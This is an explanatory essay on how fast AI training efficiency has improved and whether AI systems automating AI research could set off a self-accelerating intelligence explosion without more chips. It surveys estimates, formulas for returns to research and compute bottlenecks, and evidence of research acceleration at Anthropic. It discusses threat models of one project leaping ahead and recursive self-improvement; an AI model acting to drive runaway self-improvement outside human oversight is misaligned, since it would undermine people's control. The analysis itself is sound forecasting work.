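The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a second estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. The median was a sixteenfold drop per year, while an average that gave more weight to the levels the analyst trusted was about sixtyfold.

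This method can go badly wrong when two models come out close together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Ho, gives an example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. That figure is implausible, and xAI had probably used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

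MIRI measured what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the resources needed to match an ability that somebody has already reached. Matching an ability usually takes fewer resources than reaching it first, partly because a smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the December paper with Ho, disputed MIRI's method but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Developers also train later models more heavily for the tests that researchers use to compare them, which makes progress look faster.

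| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | about 1.7× | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Language models on many tests | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | The same | 10× | 2× to 400× |
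| MIRI, expectation for the next year | Catching up with an existing model | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's own best guess | All training, including the later stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho added that he was unsure of his guess. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 study wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study found. The safest conclusion is that software has made training several times cheaper every year. That would be very fast progress, but it doesn't show that researchers had several good ideas a year.

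### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by training a small modern language model, replacing one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed to do equally well. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for what they could not test, they got a total below 100, while the 2024 study had found 22,000.

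Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the missing factor to how the gains change with size. Before 2017 the best language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage with one another directly. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

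For each design, the model's error falls as a power of the compute, *C*, but the Transformer's error falls faster. Its advantage is therefore not a fixed number. It grows as

gain ∝ *C*^*p*, with *p* = 1 − (LSTM's exponent ÷ Transformer's exponent)

where *C* is the compute spent on the LSTM. If both exponents were the same, *p* would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every size. The paper's figures imply a *p* of about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the Transformer's lead.

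Extrapolated to the compute that companies used in 2023, the switch to the Transformer is worth a factor of 352, or about 8.5 doublings. A discovery about how to divide compute between a larger network and more text added a factor of 3.7. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended in 2020 putting most of the compute into a larger network, but DeepMind found in 2022 that the network and the amount of text should grow together. All the other changes were worth a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings. In the 2024 study, the Transformer's estimated gain was only sevenfold, about a fifth of the total in doublings.

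So efficiency can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use one recent version of the Transformer and differ only in size. Because compute is growing, their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The weak point is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments using at most about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to training runs thousands of times larger. Ho called this "heroic" but still found the argument fairly persuasive. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the figure of 352. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

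Another likely source is better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that people credit algorithms with any progress that compute does not explain, though much of it comes from better text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested a version of this in September 2026 for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public language model design and the best-known public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design was worth a factor of 3.7.

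Together these gains come to only 1.57-fold a year, half the rate in the 2024 study. Patel and Han think work on design mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, since big networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect that careful filtering matters more for a small model, which has little capacity to spare for bad data. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, while Llama 3.1 used more than three million times as many, counted the same way.

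### Does an idea that pays off only at scale count as insight?

The Transformer was an insight, a new idea from a few people about how a network should handle language, and it changed the whole field. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, it was also a large insight, the kind Yudkowsky predicted and Hanson doubted. The history of designs since 2012 looks much more like one huge step and many tiny ones than like thousands of equal steps.

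But an insight like the Transformer gives the largest advantage to whoever has the most chips, whereas Yudkowsky needed one that would let a clever team do without them. If a small team had secretly invented the Transformer in 2012 with only enough compute for a small model, they would have been about eight times better off than their rivals, which is a useful lead but nowhere near enough to build a modern chatbot. To get a factor of 352, they would have needed the compute of a large company in 2023.

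Recognising such an insight may also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago group's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea could look worse than the existing method in a small experiment and turn out better in a big one. A researcher who could run only small experiments would discard such an idea.

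The results on data support Hanson more clearly. Improving a collection of text takes thousands of small decisions about what to keep, which closely matches his description of how tools improve. Companies also buy content. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. This resembles Cyc's strategy, except that the model learns from the material instead of storing it as rules.

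Hanson was also right, at least up to late 2025, that no project would pull far ahead. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten best models came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another, a lead of less than five months at 0.55 units a year. Knowledge has also passed between AIs more easily than Yudkowsky expected, because one network can learn from another's answers even if their internal designs differ. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute.

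Yudkowsky could reply that this record covers only the years before AIs did much of their own research, and that a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. A large company could also find an advance as important as the Transformer and keep it secret. Google published the Transformer, but the leading companies now publish much less about their methods. He and Hanson argued about whether one project could leap ahead, and that project need not be small.

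### A simpler method in the brain?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the next big insight, unlike the Transformer, will make today's huge computers unnecessary. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains roughly 100 million similar small units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning method throughout. The genome that specifies the method is short, a point Yudkowsky had also made. People used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, though their ancestors on the African savannah had no need for rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found and that language models lack.

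Byrnes guesses that a method like the brain's could train an AI to human level on about one gaming graphics card, a thousand times less compute than companies were using for language models in 2022. He expects the method to seem useless for a long time, because it would start from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did, instead of copying human writing. Once it began to do impressive things, getting it far beyond human ability might take zero to thirty person-years of work and at most about two years of calendar time.

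This leads to the sudden, local jump that Yudkowsky describes, but without a seed AI. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough at research to redesign itself would already have the method that matters, so self-improvement would only speed up the last stage of development.

In 2025 Yudkowsky restated his case with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AIs are "grown, not crafted", and the dangerous one in their story belongs to a company with a vast number of chips. So they have given up the idea that builders must understand the mind they are building. But they still fear insight, because another idea like the Transformer could let someone build a dangerous AI with much less computing power. They want international monitoring of any cluster with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research into more efficient methods.

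The brain shows that a learner can manage with far less data. A teenager has heard something like a hundred million words, and Llama 3.1 learned from roughly 150,000 times as many tokens. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better at learning from less data in the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow.

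The claim about the gaming card is much harder to believe. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes's estimate therefore depends on a computer not needing most of those connections, which is possible, but no experiment supports it. The shortness of the genome is also weak evidence, because the genome doesn't include what a brain gains from growing up.

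Researchers have also found several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba and a modernised LSTM, that roughly match it but do not clearly beat it. Believers in scale will say that the differences between designs no longer matter. Byrnes can answer that all these designs learn mainly by predicting text, so they may share a limit that a different kind of learner would not have. But companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning, which does not rely on copying people, weakens his claim that language models cannot get far beyond existing human knowledge.

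If the method exists, more people can now look for it. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations while growing up. Renting chips to do that many cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many university departments could afford. Each year without a discovery should therefore lower confidence that the method exists a little more than a year did when nobody could run the experiment.

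A clear sign of progress through insight would be a network that learned language from scratch on about as many words as a child hears, and could then reason as well as a model trained on a thousand times more. A less dramatic sign would be a new design that beat the Transformer in small experiments and whose lead grew with every increase in compute, as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM did. An idea that cut the compute small models need by a factor of a hundred would be even more surprising, since no idea from 2012 to 2023 came close in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

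Byrnes expects that language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, however much scale and engineering people add. He says it would count against his view if one did.

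## Can AI software keep improving without more chips?

In 1998 Yudkowsky predicted that an AI could reach a point where it kept improving on the same hardware by rewriting itself. People who expect an intelligence explosion today usually make a similar claim about all the software at an AI company. Suppose AI systems can do all of the company's research and the company buys no more chips. The AIs find a way to train a better model with the same compute, or to run twice as many copies of the current one, and this improved workforce looks for the next improvement.

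Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* distinguishes the software loop from two slower ones, one in which AIs design better chips and another in which AIs and robots build more of them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, counts everything except compute as software, including training methods, ways of getting more out of a finished model, and synthetic data. It estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress if nobody deliberately slows it down. If so, the explosion would not have to wait for new chips and could happen quickly and inside one company, much as Yudkowsky pictured.

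### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Better software lets a company run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Economists compare the two with a number called *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. As a formula,

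*S* = *R*^*r*

where *S* is the level of the software and *R* is the cumulative research effort, both set to 1 at the start. To double *S*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But by then the software is twice as efficient, and twice as many AIs are doing the research on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes

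2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 79% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 135% of the time.

| *r* | Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | Time it takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
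|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 79% | About 2 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 135% | Nearly 27 years |

The threshold is *r* = 1, which corresponds to *k* = 1 in the reactor comparison. Above it, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, 29 months in the first row of the table, so the formula must fail before then.

An explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. In the first row, each doubling takes 59% more research than the last, yet progress still accelerates. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the one before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarised their argument in November 2026. Their finding makes an explosion less likely, but rules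 one out only if ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to push *r* below 1.

The formula also assumes that a thousand researchers working in parallel get as much done as one researcher working a thousand times as long. In practice, they duplicate some of one another's work. If research output rises only as the square root of the number of researchers, and *r* still measures how software responds to that number, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last in the first row and 116% as long in the third. Duplication makes both the speedup and the slowdown more gradual but doesn't change the threshold between them.

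Another assumption is that every gain helps immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also from Forethought, shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the company always needs at least a month to train each new model, the gain per month could keep rising, making progress faster than exponential, but progress would never reach infinity.

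### What *r* has been in the past

Nobody can observe *r* for AI systems doing research yet, because no company has handed all its research to them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used the record of human researchers, comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If research effort and software efficiency both tripled every year, *r* is 1.

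The best data came from computer vision, where Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI had found that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. The Forethought researchers raised this figure because more efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model, and a smarter AI researcher is more useful than another copy of the old one. They then lowered it because human researchers had always had a growing supply of chips, which let them run more experiments and find new easy improvements at each larger scale of training. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would have neither advantage.

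After these adjustments, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. At 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 61% as long. They guessed that once AI had automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. The adjustments rely heavily on judgment, so a central value above 1 is weak evidence that the true value is above 1.

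Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and the compute for experiments, had each tripled every year, giving an *r* of exactly 1. But estimates of efficiency growth vary so much that this could easily be wrong. If research effort still tripled each year, the tenfold yearly gain that Anson Ho guessed for the whole of training would give an *r* of 2.1, and the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models would give 0.4.

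### A million researchers waiting for the same chips

An AI that does research still has to test its ideas about training, and tests use compute. Critics of the software-only explosion therefore argue that a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

Whether they are right depends on how far more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company short of chips can get by with more thinking. If it is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and extra cooks soon have nothing to do. A standard formula for research output is

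*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the labour of people and AIs, and the two halves give them equal shares. Set both to 1 at the start, so that output is 1 too. When σ is below 1, *ρ* is negative, and *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of

(½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

An unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the speed of research if σ is 0.5, and would make it 16 times as fast if σ is 0.8.

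| Elasticity (σ) | Research output with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on how development costs are split between researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two thirds, the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5.

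A sixteenfold speed-up would still get through ten years of work in under eight months, but it would happen only once. After reaching the ceiling, the company would work at a constant high speed on problems that kept getting harder, so progress would slow down again. An elasticity a little below 1 therefore allows a dramatic burst of progress but not a runaway one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion requires in each case. When σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1, as in the simple formula. When σ is exactly 1 and the shares are equal, a lack of compute cancels half of each gain in labour, so *r* has to be above 2. When σ is below 1, adding labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion is possible only if each idea makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a team of human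 researchers of constant size could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Research labour can have the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) describes research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. If people must still do a tenth of the work, making the rest instantaneous speeds up research at most tenfold. Running AIs more efficiently does not remove this limit, so an intelligence explosion also depends on whether AIs become capable enough to take over the remaining tasks. The paper leaves out the compute bottleneck, which would be a further limit.

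### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are substitutes, companies should have moved most of their spending to compute. If they are complements, companies should have bought more compute but spent a smaller share of their budget on it.

They collected 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes and an explosion possible.

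Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful as models grow. This reverses the price trend. If compute gets ten times cheaper while the largest models get a hundred times bigger, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. Companies had kept spending more of their budget on experiments even as each one got more expensive, as they would if researchers could not work without them. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but statistically this one could be zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

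Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of the training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The full-size version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments is the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

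The result near zero is also hard to reconcile with companies' hiring. Whitfill and Wu put the growth in staff at Anthropic and OpenAI at two to three times a year from 2022 to 2024. The number of full-size experiments is constant in the data, so if extra people had been useless without more such experiments, nearly all that hiring would have been wasted. Yet software kept improving. The headcounts include sales and product staff, though, so they are a poor measure of research labour.

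Supporters of a software explosion point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms make the largest model more powerful, and if experiments have to scale up with it, the company can't run any more of them than before. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

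### What experiments cost

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

This differs greatly from Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one third, although part of the gap may arise because the sources count different things as research. A wrong figure would matter little if the actual share had stayed the same, because their method relies on changes over time. But if companies moved from one large run with a few tests towards mostly tests, the second estimate would be unreliable.

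The 90% also shows how highly OpenAI valued experiments. If careful thought could have replaced them, the company would presumably have hired more researchers and bought fewer chips.

Testing one change by repeating the full training of Llama 3.1 would cost about $60 million at two dollars per chip-hour. A run a thousandth of that size would cost about $60,000. If researchers could perfectly predict the result of the large run from the small one, they could do a thousand experiments for the same money.

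The size of this saving does not affect whether an explosion happens. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant saving, however large, raises the ceiling on research but does not remove it. To remove the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. That is possible in principle, since a better theory of how networks learn would improve those predictions.

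Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting what works at larger scale. The changes that Karpathy's agent found on a small network also improved a larger one, but the method that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly. A small test would also have greatly understated the Transformer's advantage.

According to Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI has become so good at, where persistence turns up results that people had missed. But testing a training idea requires training a model, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with very little computation. The comparison works best for tasks such as speeding up existing code.

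Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the dependence on scale. Suppose a model's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms. With both at 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raised *A* to 1,000 on the same chips, capability would still be 100, because the better algorithms would have no use until the company had more compute. In such a world no amount of automated research could produce an explosion on fixed chips.

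They also suggest that the past might be misleading. Companies expected to have several times more compute every year, so they looked for ideas that work at a larger scale and had little reason to look for ones that help with a fixed amount of compute. AIs on a fixed stock of chips would look for the second kind, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The formula for *r* describes a company in which AI does all the research. In 2026 people still do it with AI's help, so a better model makes research faster by an amount that somebody has to measure. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

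*r* × (how much research effort rises with a model's capability) × (how much capability rises with software efficiency)

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is used here to measure capability, each doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to sustain itself, which means roughly 15% more research for each point.

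One estimate of how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its baseline. That model dates from February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point. Even that gain, which is very likely overstated, seems too small for the loop to sustain itself. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

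That conclusion depends heavily on *r* being 1. If software efficiency really improves tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the same 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think each new point adds more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

A second estimate of the same quantity in their paper supports the opposite conclusion. Going by older studies, one point on the index is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. How much this adds to research depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AIs. If that share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. For each point to add 15%, companies would have to spend half the budget on running AIs if a point is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. No company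 publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not give the starting share.

Even a loop that passes the test may later fail it. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating it reduces the total by half, and no further savings are possible. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary progress a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI is much better at improving software that it can test with few resources.

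The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He calculates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, the same shortfall as when a tenth of research spending goes on running AIs. His main evidence is OpenAI's record of its agents' performance on real research tasks. They succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. With 80% reliability, they could do tasks that take a person up to about 15 minutes, and their July results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview was 80% reliable at tasks of about three hours.

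Naam concedes that he is comparing different kinds of tasks. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the models improved, which would keep the success rate flat while the agents got better. AI can speed up research a great deal while needing constant help, so the 15-minute figure is better evidence of how far away full automation is than of how fast progress is now.

In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, based partly on the scores of unreleased models that Naam could not have seen.

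The finding weakens Naam's case but says little about fixed chips, because Anthropic's supply was growing. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that this leaves the compute for experiments. He used a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

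If AI makes labour four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress is four times as fast. Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute because its researchers could suddenly use it. Once Tadepalli allowed for this, AI's share of the speed-up fell from METR's 80% to under 50%. His calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. If they are stronger complements, the added compute accounts for even more of the speed-up.

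Anthropic's staff told METR in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By Cunningham and colleagues' test, a twelvefold gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be enough for software to keep improving without more chips if the internal model scored no more than 16 points higher than Sonnet. Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points higher, and the internal model was presumably better still, so the gain probably falls short. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

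METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop Anthropic from making further progress in the next twelve months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic had also redacted the analysis behind it. A company that keeps adding compute can go a long time without reaching the limit it would face with a fixed amount.

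### What would change each side's mind

The direct test is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and say a company could do it more cheaply by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

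Asking managers how much more they would produce with twice as many researchers would reveal little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour and compute have equal shares, doubling labour on fixed compute multiplies output by 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 when σ is 2, and no manager could tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, output would rise about 2 times in the first case and 30 times in the second. A useful experiment would therefore have to give some teams a hundred times more AI labour and no more chips, which has only recently become possible.

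How companies divide their spending could also help show whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, the share of the budget spent on experiments should rise as AI labour gets cheaper, because experiments become the scarce input. The share spent on AI labour should rise instead if they are substitutes. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding agents fits substitution, but it may only show that the company started using the agents when they became good enough.

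The case for a software-only explosion would be weaker if software efficiency kept improving at its old rate as agents multiplied, or if most of the improvements agents found in small experiments disappeared in large ones. Stronger evidence against it would be a finding that Anthropic's speed-up followed its purchases of research chips and levelled off when they did. That would mean the company had found a very good way to use more chips but still needed them to speed up further.

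The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a laboratory that doubled its software efficiency several times on the same research compute, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Naam should also reconsider if OpenAI's agents went from 15 minutes of reliable unaided research to several days, especially on tasks that researchers had not chosen to suit the agents. Cunningham and colleagues would have to change their verdict if controlled trials, rather than staff surveys, found that each new point on the index added 15% or more to research.
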